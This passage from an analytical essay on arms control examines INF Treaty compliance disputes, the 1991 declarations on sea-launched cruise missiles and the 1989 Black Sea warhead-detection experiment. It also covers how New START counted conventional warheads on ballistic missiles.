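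Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed and was ground-launched, but said its range was only 480 kilometers. In January 2019 its military showed foreign officials a launcher and a canister near Moscow. Officers said the missile had a heavier warhead than an older model and therefore flew slightly less far. The United States and its main allies stayed away, saying that displaying a parked missile could not prove its range. Their objection was reasonable, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly until its fuel ran out, and observers cannot tell from a canister how much fuel is inside. But the United States never published the flight data behind its accusation, so other countries had to choose between the two governments' statements.

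The negotiators had faced a similar question in 1987 over the SS-23, a missile the Soviet Union had long said could not reach 500 kilometers. Gorbachev ended the argument by agreeing to destroy the missiles.

#### The Mk 41 launcher

Russia, in turn, accused the United States of violating the treaty with its missile defense sites in Romania and Poland. The sites use the Mk 41, a vertical launcher that can fire Tomahawks from Navy ships. Russia argued that the Mk 41 became a banned GLCM launcher when placed on land, whatever the United States kept in it.

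American officials answered that the sites held only defensive interceptors, which the treaty allowed, and lacked the software and fire-control equipment to launch a Tomahawk. They said the United States had never fired a GLCM from the Mk 41. This was a good defense under the treaty's wording, because a launcher became a GLCM launcher by containing or launching a ground-launched missile, and launches from ships did not count. It was less reassuring to Russian planners, who could see the launcher but not its software. In January 2022, after the treaty had ended, the United States offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the two sites, in return for similar access to two Russian missile bases. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the offer led to no agreement.

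#### Armed drones

Russia also argued that American armed drones such as the Predator and the Reaper were ground-launched cruise missiles. They fit the treaty's literal definition quite well, since they are unmanned and self-propelled, fly by aerodynamic lift, and deliver weapons over more than 500 kilometers. The United States replied that a missile flies one way and destroys itself, while a drone takes off from a runway and returns after firing its weapons.

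The American reading is closer to what the negotiators had in mind in 1987, when neither country had such aircraft, but it would not exempt every drone. One-way attack drones like the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia has launched at Ukraine since 2022, take off from a ground launcher and explode at the target. Under the American reading, the treaty would have banned those with enough range as missiles.

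### What the ban cost

Perle's warning about the loss of conventional missiles came true more slowly for the United States than for Russia, because American ships and bombers could still launch conventional cruise missiles. Russia had a weaker navy and relied more on land forces. In 2007 Russian Defense Minister Sergei Ivanov called the ban on medium-range ballistic missiles the "gravest mistake" and said that such missiles "would be quite useful for us".

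Part of the complaint was that the ban bound only the United States, Russia and the other Soviet successor states. Bohlen and colleagues count nine other countries that had ground-launched ballistic missiles in the forbidden range by January 2012, including China, which treated its conventional ones as an important part of its defenses. Russia proposed a worldwide ban in 2007. The United States first supported the idea but then rejected a single rule for every region, and no third country offered to give up its missiles. In 2011 the former American officials John Bolton and Paula DeSutter proposed leaving the treaty unless it could be extended to at least China, Iran and North Korea.

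Shortly before the treaty collapsed, an article published by Russia Matters proposed replacing it with a limit on non-strategic nuclear warheads. The limit would have let both countries build conventional missiles again, but it would also have required them to verify warhead numbers, which they had avoided doing in 1987.

### Ground-launched missiles after 2019

The treaty expired on August 2, 2019, six months after the United States announced its withdrawal (National Security Archive, 2019). On August 18, the American military launched a conventional Tomahawk from a ground-based Mk 41 launcher on San Nicolas Island, off California. The missile flew more than 500 kilometers. The Pentagon said the system differed from the one in Romania, which may well be true, but the test showed that a Mk 41 on land could fire a Tomahawk once equipped to do so.

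The US Army later built a truck-drawn launcher, Typhon, that fires SM-6 missiles and conventional Tomahawks. It took the launcher to the Philippines in April 2024 and to Australia for an exercise in 2025. In July 2024 the American and German governments announced plans to station such weapons in Germany from 2026.

In 2019, Russia declared a moratorium on deploying missiles of the formerly banned ranges, as long as the United States did not deploy them either. NATO governments did not take this seriously because they believed that Russia had already deployed the 9M729. On August 4, 2025, the Russian foreign ministry ended the moratorium. It cited American launchers in Europe, the Philippines and Australia, according to Dnevni avaz's *Rusija ukida historijsku zabranu postavljanja nuklearnih raketa*, a Bosnian news report. These launchers fired conventional missiles, but that made no difference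 to Russia's argument.

In February 2026, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko said that Russia was willing to discuss the missiles planned for Germany and would answer any new threat with a stronger force of its own, according to Mail.ru's *МИД РФ заявил о готовности обсуждать с США вопрос размещения ракет*. Later that year, Andrei Belousov, head of the Russian delegation to a Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, said that the United States and its allies had rejected Russia's proposals for restraint, according to Lebanon24's *موسكو*.

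Russia has also deployed a new dual-capable ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, whose range would have put it under the ban. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* ends its chronology with the Oreshnik in Belarus. When Russia first fired one at Ukraine, in November 2024, the missile carried no nuclear weapon, but nobody watching could have known that from its flight. The Russian government said it had sent the United States an automatic warning thirty minutes before the launch.

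## Sea-launched cruise missiles and the 1991 political declarations

Neither the INF Treaty nor START I limited the Tomahawks on American ships. Instead, on July 31, 1991, the day the two presidents signed START I, the US secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister exchanged declarations about sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs). Each government promised to state every year how many long-range nuclear SLCMs it planned to deploy, and never to deploy more than 880. Within ten weeks, both had announced that they would take all such missiles off their ships.

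### The Tomahawk versions and their launchers

The US Navy bought nuclear and conventional Tomahawks for attacking targets on land, and conventional antiship missiles that flew out over the sea and searched for a target. It planned for roughly 4,000 missiles, 758 of them nuclear. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a Navy count, from shortly before the 1991 Gulf War, of 975 conventional land-attack missiles and 527 antiship missiles.

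A ship's launcher looked the same whether it held a nuclear or a conventional Tomahawk. Each missile came fully assembled in a sealed canister or capsule, which the crew loaded without opening. A satellite photograph of a destroyer showed rows of hatches, any of which might cover a nuclear Tomahawk, a conventional one or an antiaircraft missile. In 1991, 35 surface ships and 55 submarines could fire Tomahawks, and the Navy planned to reach 99 ships and about 90 submarines. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Cruise Missiles* (2015) points out that the Tomahawk greatly increased the number of vessels that could launch a nuclear weapon.

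START I dealt with a similar uncertainty about bombers by attributing a fixed number of warheads to each aircraft, and the Office of Technology Assessment listed an attribution rule among the options for SLCMs. If each of the 189 planned vessels had counted for ten nuclear missiles, as a B-52 with cruise missiles did, the fleet would have added 1,890 warheads to the American total. That is nearly a third of the 6,000 that START I allowed, and two and a half times the number of nuclear Tomahawks the Navy wanted. Ships and submarines also have many important jobs, most of them unrelated to nuclear weapons, and a limit on the vessels would have restricted those jobs too. RAND's *Cruise Missile Arms Control* describes this as a more fundamental problem than the resemblance between the missiles.

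Most of the Soviet navy's SLCMs, by contrast, were antiship missiles with ranges below 600 kilometers, and most of those could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The Soviet navy had no long-range conventional land-attack missile, so any long-range Soviet SLCM aimed at land was nuclear, while an American one was more likely to be conventional. A rule that treated all long-range SLCMs as nuclear would have deprived the United States of most of its Tomahawks without any loss to the Soviet Union.

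### Were these missiles strategic?

For most of the START negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted nuclear SLCMs inside the treaty. Fetter and von Hippel (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, summarize the Soviet argument that without restrictions on this new weapon, an agreement on other strategic weapons could become meaningless. A Tomahawk cost about $1.3 million, so a government that had cut its ballistic missiles to meet START's ceiling could have bought a thousand cruise missiles for $1.3 billion, plus the cost of the nuclear warheads. The practical obstacle was that most launchers were already full of conventional missiles that the Navy needed for other missions.

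The American government said it refused because nuclear SLCMs were not strategic weapons and limits on them were "inherently unverifiable", according to the analysis kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

The first reason was weak. START I counted a bomber with nuclear cruise missiles as a strategic weapon if the missiles could fly more than 600 kilometers. A nuclear Tomahawk could fly about 2,500 kilometers and reach Soviet cities from the sea. The Navy's own case for the missile also weakened the claim. Linton Brooks, an arms control official on the National Security Council staff who later led the American START delegation, argued in 1988 that nuclear SLCMs strengthened deterrence by placing additional reserve nuclear weapons on ships that the Soviet Union could not target. Holding weapons in reserve for use after a nuclear attack on the United States is a strategic purpose by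 most definitions.

Self-interest explains the American position better. The United States was ahead in both nuclear and conventional SLCMs and, as Fetter and von Hippel observe, felt no urgency about limiting them. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, many analysts thought the greatest drawback of a limit on nuclear SLCMs was that it might also restrict the conventional ones.

### Could inspectors have verified a limit?

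Several people proposed ways to verify limits on sea-launched cruise missiles. Thomas suggested inspecting factories, maintenance sites, and the ships and submarines where crews loaded or deployed the missiles. Others proposed tags and seals. A tag is a label that nobody can copy or move to another missile. In 1989 American negotiators showed the Soviet delegation a tag from Sandia National Laboratories that used reflective particles.

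Combined, these measures might have placed inspectors at the gate of the Tomahawk factory, much as the INF Treaty had already placed American inspectors at Votkinsk. They would have X-rayed each canister or measured its radiation, then put a tag on every conventional missile and a seal across its canister. Later, other inspectors would have boarded ships to read the tags and look for broken seals. An untagged missile, or a tagged one with a broken seal, would have been a violation.

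The seal matters because a government could otherwise pass a conventional missile through the gate and make it nuclear afterward. The Office of Technology Assessment described two designs that would allow this, one with a fully exchangeable warhead and one with a conventional warhead that could later accept a small nuclear component. According to unclassified accounts, no American or Soviet long-range SLCM had either feature. X-raying a random sample of deployed missiles could have exposed such a design, and the office thought any future agreement would probably have to ban convertible missiles.

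Missiles that never passed the gate were a bigger problem. Cruise missiles lack what the office called "choke points", places every missile has to pass through. They are small, and a factory that makes them looks like many other factories. Missiles from a second, secret production line would have gone straight to a secret store without inspectors having a chance to tag them.

Inspectors' chance of finding illegal missiles depends heavily on whether the missiles are at sea or in storage. Suppose a fleet carries 1,000 missiles, all declared conventional, and inspectors may examine 50 of them at random each year. If 50 are secretly nuclear, the inspectors have a 93 percent chance of finding at least one in a year. If only five are nuclear, the chance falls to 23 percent. If the nuclear missiles are in a warehouse the inspectors do not know about, the chance is zero, however many there are.

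The Office of Technology Assessment reached similar conclusions about agreements that would limit nuclear SLCMs and allow conventional ones. It thought the United States could monitor everyday deployments on ships, though this might require inspections on board. It did not think monitoring could find hidden stockpiles or a small number of illegal missiles at sea, and it expected preparations to load them to be very hard to detect. Monitoring could still force a cheater to use secret facilities, which are costly and might be discovered.

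Some contemporaries were more optimistic. *Dispelling Myths about Verification of Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (Lewis, Ride and Townsend, 1989) argued that secret production and deployment would be harder than people assumed, and described how a total ban on nuclear SLCMs might work. Lewis, Ride and Townsend also rejected the idea that inspections would be too intrusive for either navy to accept, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Difficulty of Warhead Detection Is Disputed*. *Political and Technical Verification Issues of Limitations on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (Myers, 1989), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, found no technological barriers as such.

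Whether a limit was verifiable therefore depended on how much undetected cheating a government could tolerate. In the worst case that American analysts discussed, a small number of hidden SLCMs would strike command centers by surprise to delay the American response to a larger attack. This would have required nearly perfect surprise and timing, and many military analysts doubted that anyone would try it. SLCMs could have contributed significantly to an attack on missile silos only in the hundreds or thousands, and that many would have been much harder to hide. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1992 that even hundreds of secret nuclear SLCMs might not be alarming while each side still had several thousand strategic weapons, but that this would change if the two countries made much deeper cuts.

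The description "inherently unverifiable" was thus accurate for a hidden stockpile but exaggerated for missiles on ships. The measures that could have verified what ships carried were the ones the Navy least wanted. It opposed letting Soviet officials aboard, and it had a policy of neither confirming nor denying that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, because many foreign ports objected to such weapons. Even an inspection that found no nuclear weapons would have damaged this policy, because a port could then have asked for the same assurance about the next ship.

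An article in the Naval Submarine League's archive gave another reason why inspections would have spread. An agreement that limited only nuclear missiles would still have required checks that the conventional ones were conventional. Most of the missiles that Soviet inspectors wanted to examine would have been outside the limit.

### The Black Sea experiment

Radiation detectors offered a way to recognize a nuclear missile without opening it. At their summit in December 1987, the American and Soviet governments agreed to hold joint experiments on verifying SLCM limits. The American government did nothing to carry out the agreement, according to Cochran, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. He arranged a private experiment, which the American government opposed, with Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who advised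 Gorbachev.

Soviet scientists disagreed about how far away detectors could find warheads. Cochran (2011) recalls in *The Black Sea Experiment* that one academician had claimed a range of kilometers, while a joint study by American and Soviet scientists estimated tens of meters. The head of a Soviet weapons laboratory strongly objected to the experiment, and Gorbachev reportedly overruled him.

On July 5, 1989, the Soviet cruiser *Slava* was anchored off Yalta with a nuclear-armed antiship missile in one of its 16 launch tubes. The navy had removed the other missiles. Two teams of scientists brought seven kinds of detector. The navy told them which tube was loaded, so the experiment tested whether detectors could confirm a known warhead and showed less about whether they could find a hidden one.

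| Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American high-purity germanium (gamma rays) | On the launch tube, about 0.7 m from the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Soviet germanium (gamma rays) | On the launch tube | Similar measurement with less detail |
| American and Soviet portable sodium iodide, one each (gamma rays) | Carried by hand | Added nothing to the germanium results |
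| Soviet sodium iodide array (gamma rays) | On a vessel passing alongside | Did not detect the warhead |
| Soviet truck-mounted sodium iodide (gamma rays) | On shore | Did not detect the warhead |
| Soviet helium-3 (neutrons) | On helicopters, about 30 m and 76 m away | Detected the warhead at both distances |

The energies of gamma rays identify the material that emitted them, so a precise detector can distinguish plutonium from, say, the natural radioactivity in a steel deck. A KGB officer stood over the Americans to enforce a ten-minute limit, but they added set-up and calibration periods and collected 24 minutes of data. Their detector registered 393 counts per second on the loaded tube, 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the open deck.

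Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, calculated that their detector could have identified the uranium and plutonium from no more than about 4 meters above the warhead. From the side of the tube, the limit was 3 meters for the plutonium and 1.5 for the uranium. Looking only for extra radiation would not have helped much. The natural background on the ship varied by a factor of two over 30 meters, so the warhead would have stood out only within 2 to 5 meters. Larger detectors or longer measurements could not have overcome this variation.

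The Soviet helicopters did better because they measured neutrons, which come from a plutonium isotope present in the warhead as an impurity. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in a paper also titled *The Black Sea Experiment*, divided the ship into ten zones and required a signal three standard deviations above the expected background to count as a detection. In the zone with the missile, the nearer helicopter measured 6.9 counts per second above background, well over the threshold of about 2.5. The farther one measured 2.9, just over its threshold of 2.7. The designers intended the system to work at 100 to 150 meters, but the results from the *Slava* do not show that it could.

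Belyaev and colleagues also reported that the Soviet navy had flown this equipment past NATO ships in 1978 and 1979 and detected nuclear weapons on several American ones. They named the frigate *Truett*, the destroyer *Barry* and the aircraft carrier *America*. If they were right, the Soviet navy sometimes knew about nuclear weapons that the US Navy's policy of neither confirming nor denying kept secret from the public in foreign ports.

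A government that wanted to cheat could have evaded the detectors in several ways. A thick layer of tungsten inside the launch tube would have hidden the warhead from the gamma-ray instruments, although inspectors could have found the tungsten by looking inside the tube or passing gamma rays through it. The crew could in theory have moved the warhead to a shielded box during an inspection. Moving the whole missile below deck did not look possible on the *Slava* without a crane from another ship. Scientists from both countries agreed that warheads near a nuclear reactor would also be very hard to find. This was a serious limitation because more than half of the American vessels that could fire Tomahawks were nuclear-powered submarines. Detectors on ships also could not find missiles stored ashore.

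The two sides also had to consider whether the measurements revealed the warhead's design. Fetter and colleagues tried to reconstruct the design from their data and found that many combinations of size, mass and materials fitted equally well. Russian weapons laboratories disputed this conclusion. Scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, later compared the data with a library of American designs and, Cochran heard, worked out the general type of warhead. A detector that recorded only a few narrow bands of energy would have revealed less.

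The experiment showed that inspectors standing next to an ordinary launcher could recognize a nuclear missile without opening it. That removed one argument against inspections on ships, but the American position did not change. In September 1989, at a meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the two governments agreed to set SLCMs aside and proceed with the rest of START. (The *Slava* later became the *Moskva* and now lies at the bottom of the Black Sea. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) recalled the experiment in a discussion of how anyone could check a satellite for a nuclear warhead.)

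### What the declarations required

The two governments announced the main terms in a joint statement in June 1990 and exchanged the full declarations a year later. The texts were the same apart from the names of the countries:

- Every year, each side would declare the maximum number of long-range nuclear SLCMs that it planned to deploy in each of the next five years. "Long-range" meant above 600 kilometers.
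- Each side could revise its forecast annually, up or down. If the United States declared in 1992 that it would deploy 300 missiles in 1994, it could declare a different number for 1994 the following year.
- No forecast could exceed 880 missiles in any year. The limit applied to missiles on board ships and submarines. Either side could own as many as it liked.
- For nuclear SLCMs with ranges of 300 to 600 kilometers, the two sides would exchange the number deployed each year in confidence. These missiles did not count toward the 880.
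- Each side would tell the other, also in confidence, which classes of ship and submarine could carry nuclear SLCMs.
- Neither side would produce or deploy an SLCM with more than one nuclear weapon.
- Both would continue to look for "mutually acceptable and effective methods of verification".

The declarations did not cover conventional SLCMs of any range. They also did not require nuclear missiles to look different from conventional ones, whereas START I required this for new types of long-range ALCM. If the United States had declared 300 nuclear missiles, the Soviet government would have learned how many there were supposed to be, but not which ships carried them or how to recognize them.

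The clause on shorter ranges was a compromise. The United States wanted the main declaration to cover shorter-range missiles because a Soviet submarine near the coast could use them against American ports. The Soviet Union, the only one of the two with such missiles, preferred a threshold of 600 kilometers and cited the protocol to SALT II as a precedent.

The cap of 880 exceeded the 758 nuclear Tomahawks the United States planned to buy, and the Navy would never have had all of them at sea at once. The United States could therefore have kept the promise without changing anything. The ban on missiles with several warheads was equally easy to accept, since neither side had such missiles and the United States had no plans for them.

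Because the limit covered only deployed missiles, a government could also have kept 880 at sea and 2,000 more in storage. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that ships in port could load SLCMs within hours, although ships already at sea might take days or weeks to become available. A government with such a reserve could have exceeded the cap quickly in a crisis, and the other side had no right to inspect its ships. The United States did not plan to own enough nuclear Tomahawks to exceed the cap.

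The forecasts had some value because they gave military planners an official number for the nuclear SLCMs the other side would have in five years, and a government whose ships turned out to carry more would have to explain itself. The weak legal form also made agreement easier. American law required a treaty or an act of Congress for any commitment that would "obligate" the country to limit its armaments. The administration reasoned that a politically binding declaration did not create such an obligation, and it sent the text to the Senate only for information. The Soviet promise about the Backfire bomber was also only politically binding.

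### The withdrawals of 1991

Thomas Cochran had already suggested a simpler arrangement, in which both countries would store their tactical naval weapons ashore. After talking with the chief Soviet arms negotiator around the time of the Black Sea experiment, he told General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the Soviet Union would probably do this if the United States did the same. Powell rejected the idea in a letter of December 11, 1989. He said that storage ashore did not fit how the Navy operated, that loading the weapons during a crisis could send an exaggerated signal, and that nobody had found an effective way to verify the arrangement.

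Less than two years later, on September 27, 1991, President Bush ordered almost exactly this for surface ships and attack submarines, and the Navy put its nuclear Tomahawks in storage. Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals on October 5 and challenged the United States to destroy all naval nuclear weapons. Bush had said he expected a Soviet withdrawal, but he did not make the American one conditional on it or propose any monitoring.

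All of Powell's objections still stood, but the Soviet Union had changed. In August 1991 a group of officials had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and some Soviet republics were planning their own armies. The Office of Technology Assessment thought Bush most likely acted out of concern about who controlled tactical nuclear weapons and about their accidental or unauthorized use. Land-based weapons were the main worry. Some analysts speculated that Bush included naval ones because Soviet leaders had long wanted limits on them.

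Both sides carried out the withdrawals over about two years. START I entered into force only in December 1994, when the first annual declarations were also due. By then the expected number of deployed nuclear SLCMs on each side was zero, so the cap of 880 had no effect. The declarations may have helped to get START I finished, since they let the Soviet government drop its demand for a binding limit without abandoning the subject completely, but they did very little to get the missiles off the ships.

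The withdrawals achieved what a ban on deployment would have, sooner and without inspections, but both governments could still keep their nuclear SLCMs in storage, build more and develop new types. The United States also kept all its conventional Tomahawks at sea, which probably made the promise easier to keep. When the Obama administration reviewed US nuclear forces in 2010, some officials still argued for the nuclear version as a deterrent, but the Navy recommended getting rid of it and the administration agreed.

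The annual declarations were to last only as long as START I, which expired in December 2009. After that, neither government had even a political obligation to declare how many nuclear SLCMs it had at sea, and New START did not limit SLCMs.

### New nuclear SLCMs

The first Trump administration proposed a new nuclear SLCM in 2018 and defended the plan in a 2020 paper reproduced by the New Paradigms Forum. The Biden administration tried to cancel it in 2022. The administration said a low-yield warhead already on American submarine-launched ballistic missiles made the weapon unnecessary, and the Navy called it too expensive and too late, according to the Congressional Research Service.

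The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* describes how Congress required by law that the missile be ready for initial use by September 30, 2034, and the Navy set up a program office in March 2024. Liang (2024), in *U.S. Starts Work on Nuclear-Capable Missile*, reported that the Biden administration dropped its opposition to the missile that June.

The Navy wants to put the missile on Virginia-class attack submarines. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who runs the program, told Congress in 2025 that fitting it to submarines never designed for nuclear weapons was the greatest risk to delivering it in fiscal 2034, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. In September 2025 the Navy hired two companies to begin developing a launcher that fits the Virginia Payload Tube, according to NSTXL's *U.S. Navy Awards SLCM-N Launcher and Canister Prototype Effort* (2025).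 These large vertical tubes also hold conventional Tomahawks, so an observer who sees a tube's hatch will again not know whether the missile under it is nuclear or conventional.

Weapons laboratory officials said in January 2026 that the SLCM-N would use a new warhead variant called the W80-5 (Salem (2026), *W80-5 "just came up," will go on SLCM-N, weapons directors say*). The administration left the missile out of its budget request for fiscal 2027. Brandon Williams, the head of the agency that makes American nuclear warheads, said that money from an earlier spending law was keeping the work on schedule and that he expected to ask for more in fiscal 2028 (ExchangeMonitor's *Williams* (2026)). Senator Deb Fischer objected in May that the funding gap could make the Navy miss its deadline, which Congress had by then moved up to 2032 (ExchangeMonitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding,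 discourages reconciliation process* (2026)).

If the Navy deploys the missile, it will return nuclear weapons to the kind of submarine Bush removed them from. No treaty prohibits this, and the 1991 announcement has no withdrawal procedure, so the United States would not have to give notice or state a reason. New START required both for withdrawal.

Russia has since acquired the kind of weapon that the Soviet navy lacked in 1991. The Kalibr is a long-range land-attack missile for ships and submarines, and American officials describe it as dual-capable. Russian vessels have fired conventional Kalibrs at Syria since 2015 and at Ukraine since 2022. Russia now relies heavily on the conventional version of a missile that might also carry a nuclear warhead, as the United States once did with the Tomahawk, so it would lose much more from a limit on both versions than the Soviet Union would have.

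A more modest step would be for the United States and Russia to exchange data on missiles that no treaty counts, as *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) proposed. This would restore some of the information that the 1991 declarations were supposed to provide, but each government would still need a way to check the other's figures.

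## Conventionally armed ballistic missiles under New START

New START did not limit sea-launched cruise missiles, but it counted conventional warheads on ballistic missiles. The United States had no such warheads in service when Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in April 2010, and it deployed none while the treaty was in force. Negotiators wrote the rule for a planned weapon that American officials wanted to keep as an option and Russian officials wanted to ban.

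### The conventional Trident

In 2003 the US Defense Department defined a mission called prompt global strike, which was to hit a target anywhere on Earth with a conventional weapon in as little as an hour, without relying on forces stationed nearby. The Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2021) explains that after the Cold War, American planners could no longer be sure that their overseas bases would be close to the next conflict. Some targets might also be visible only briefly, and a bomber flying from the United States would need many hours to reach them. A ballistic missile could arrive within an hour, and the United States already had hundreds, all nuclear-armed.

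The Navy proposed the Conventional Trident Modification, which would have put conventional warheads on a small number of Trident II SLBMs. According to most descriptions of the plan, 12 submarines would each have carried two converted missiles, with four reentry vehicles on each missile. The other missiles on each submarine would have stayed nuclear. The Bush administration asked Congress for $127 million for fiscal 2007 to fund the plan and thought the missiles might be ready in two to four years.

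Congress rejected most of the money for a conventional Trident missile. Its members generally supported the mission, but many worried that another country might mistake the missile for a nuclear one. Vladimir Putin also warned in May 2006 that launching such a missile could provoke a full-scale nuclear counterattack.

Meanwhile, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were working on a hypersonic glider that could have launched on a modified Peacekeeper, a retired American ICBM. In this kind of weapon, called a boost-glide missile, a rocket accelerates the glider, which then flies unpowered through the atmosphere for most of the distance and can change course on the way. By the first years of the Obama administration, gliders had replaced the conventional Trident as the preferred technology. The Trident had started the argument, but it was already out of favor when the negotiators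 settled how to count it.

### How the treaty counted conventional warheads

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) summarizes several objections that Russian officials made to conventionally armed ballistic missiles during the treaty talks. Russia might not know whether an American missile in flight was nuclear, or whether it was heading for Russia. The United States could use conventional warheads on ballistic missiles to destroy important Russian targets with little warning and without using nuclear weapons. It might also replace the conventional warheads with nuclear ones later and exceed the treaty's limits.

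Russia first proposed banning conventional warheads on strategic ballistic missiles. The United States refused, saying it did not expect to use these weapons against Russia. The presidents had already agreed in July 2009 that the treaty would include a provision on the subject, according to BASIC's *Full text of Joint Understanding for START follow-on released*. The provision became one non-binding line in the preamble of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, which describes the two countries as "mindful of the impact of conventionally armed ICBMs and SLBMs on strategic stability".

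Under Article III, each deployed ICBM or SLBM counted as one toward the limit of 700 missiles and bombers, and each reentry vehicle on it counted as one warhead toward the limit of 1,550. The article does not specify what the reentry vehicle contains, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* confirms that conventional ones counted too. A Trident with four conventional reentry vehicles therefore counted as one missile and four warheads, the same as a Trident with four nuclear ones.

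Like New START, START I did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional ballistic missiles, although it did distinguish between nuclear and conventional air-launched cruise missiles. A conventional Trident II with four reentry vehicles would have counted as eight warheads under START I, which attributed eight to every Trident II, but as four under New START, which counted the reentry vehicles actually on board.

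The rule fully addressed the fear of secret rearmament, because replacing conventional warheads with nuclear ones would not have changed the total. It partly addressed the fear of a conventional attack, because once the United States reached the ceiling, it could not build a large conventional missile force without giving up nuclear weapons. It did not reduce the danger that a radar operator would mistake a conventional missile in flight for a nuclear one.

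Counting conventional warheads toward the treaty's limits also made inspections easier. An inspector at a missile base had to count the reentry vehicles on a missile, and could do this while covers hid their shape. If conventional warheads had been exempt, the inspector would also have had to establish what was inside each reentry vehicle.

### Ballast, decoys and radiation detectors

Some ballistic missiles carry decoys to confuse missile defenses. Others carry inert weights in place of removed warheads so that the missile still flies properly. These objects are not reentry vehicles and should not count, but an inspector looking at several covered shapes on the front of a missile cannot easily tell a weight from a warhead.

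Under the treaty's Eighth Agreed Statement, if a missile carried at least one nuclear-armed reentry vehicle, its non-nuclear objects did not count as warheads. The inspecting side had the right to confirm that these objects were not nuclear reentry vehicles. The inspected side could decide whether to allow radiation detectors for this, but it had a good reason to allow them if it wanted the objects left out of the count.

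Read carelessly, the exemption seems to contradict Article III. A conventional reentry vehicle is a non-nuclear object, so a country might have argued that it counted when it flew with other conventional weapons and did not count when it flew beside a nuclear one. The statement closed this gap by allowing only nuclear reentry vehicles and non-nuclear objects *other than reentry vehicles* on the same missile. Suppose a Trident has room for six objects:

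| Load | Warheads counted |
|---|---|
| Four nuclear reentry vehicles and two inert weights | 4 |
| Four conventional reentry vehicles | 4 |
| Three nuclear reentry vehicles and one conventional one | Not an allowed combination |

According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the two governments justified the restriction by their shared assumption that there is "no military utility" in mixing nuclear and conventional reentry vehicles on one missile. The assumption is plausible, because the weapons on a ballistic missile land within minutes of each other in the same general area, and a commander who has decided to use a nuclear weapon there gains very little from a conventional explosion nearby. A mixed missile would also lose the one political advantage of a conventional missile, that using it does not start a nuclear war. Still, the exemption depended on a judgment about what generals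 would want, and the two sides would have had to renegotiate it if someone had later found a use for mixed loads.

Since the parties accepted radiation detectors for checking ballast, they could in principle have used them to exempt conventional warheads as well. A detector held close to a reentry vehicle can pick up radiation from a nuclear weapon, as the Black Sea experiment had shown under more difficult conditions. But a reading only shows what the missile carried on the day of the inspection, and the owner could put a nuclear weapon on it after the inspectors left. Mistakes about ballast matter less, because the missile already counts as nuclear under the treaty and the worst result is a few uncounted warheads. Had conventional missiles been exempt, the same mistake could have left a whole force outside the limits.

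### What a small conventional force would have cost

The Navy's plan for 24 missiles and 96 reentry vehicles would have used 3.4 percent of the 700 missiles and bombers and 6.2 percent of the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed. The Obama administration argued that this was acceptable. According to *Ballistic, Yes, Non-Ballistic, No* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that conventional ballistic missiles "should be limited to a niche capability" in any case, so the United States could count them under the treaty and still keep a robust nuclear force.

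The State Department fact sheet *Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (2010), from the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, went further and claimed that the treaty did not constrain current or planned prompt strike weapons. This was true only because the plans were modest. A warhead that counts toward a ceiling is constrained, even if the ceiling is too high to affect current plans. The fact sheet listed three projects then under way, all based on gliders, which the administration did not intend to count toward the treaty's limits.

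Critics in the Senate argued that a treaty about nuclear weapons should not have counted conventional ones toward its nuclear limit, since each conventional warhead could then take the place of a nuclear one. Prompt strike was among the main subjects of the amendments that members of the Foreign Relations Committee proposed in September 2010. The committee defeated most of the amendments and included some of the others in its resolution, which it approved by 14 votes to 4.

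Later figures make it possible to check who was right. In March 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had 206 deployed Tridents with 912 warheads, and its whole force was below both ceilings. Suppose the Navy had converted 24 of the Tridents and moved their nuclear warheads to the remaining 182:

| | Actual force, March 2021 | With 24 conventional Tridents | Limit |
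|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 651 | 651 | 700 |
| Nuclear warheads, as counted | 1,357 | 1,357 | – |
| Conventional warheads | 0 | 96 | – |
| All warheads, as counted | 1,357 | 1,453 | 1,550 |

The number of missiles counted would not have changed, because the converted Tridents were already included. The remaining nuclear Tridents would have carried an average of five warheads instead of 4.4, well below the eight that START I had attributed to each. The United States would have kept all its nuclear warheads but had 24 fewer nuclear missiles to carry them, so each submarine could have attacked targets in fewer directions, and losing one missile would have meant losing more warheads.

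The rule would have begun to constrain the United States at about twice this size. In 2021 the country had room for 193 more warheads, enough for 48 more missiles with four reentry vehicles each. Those missiles would also have brought the number of deployed missiles and bombers to 699, one below the limit of 700. But the United States had already reached the separate limit of 800 launchers and bombers, so it would have had to put the new missiles in its existing empty silos.

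The critics' case was stronger in 2010 than it looks from these numbers. That May, the administration described to the Senate a force of up to 720 deployed missiles and bombers, 20 more than the treaty allowed, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates acknowledged that it would need a few more cuts. Because that force was already over the limit, any additional conventional missile would have had to replace a nuclear one. The administration was right about the eventual effect on the nuclear force partly because the United States ended up deploying fewer weapons than the treaty allowed.

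### Gliders and "new kinds" of weapon

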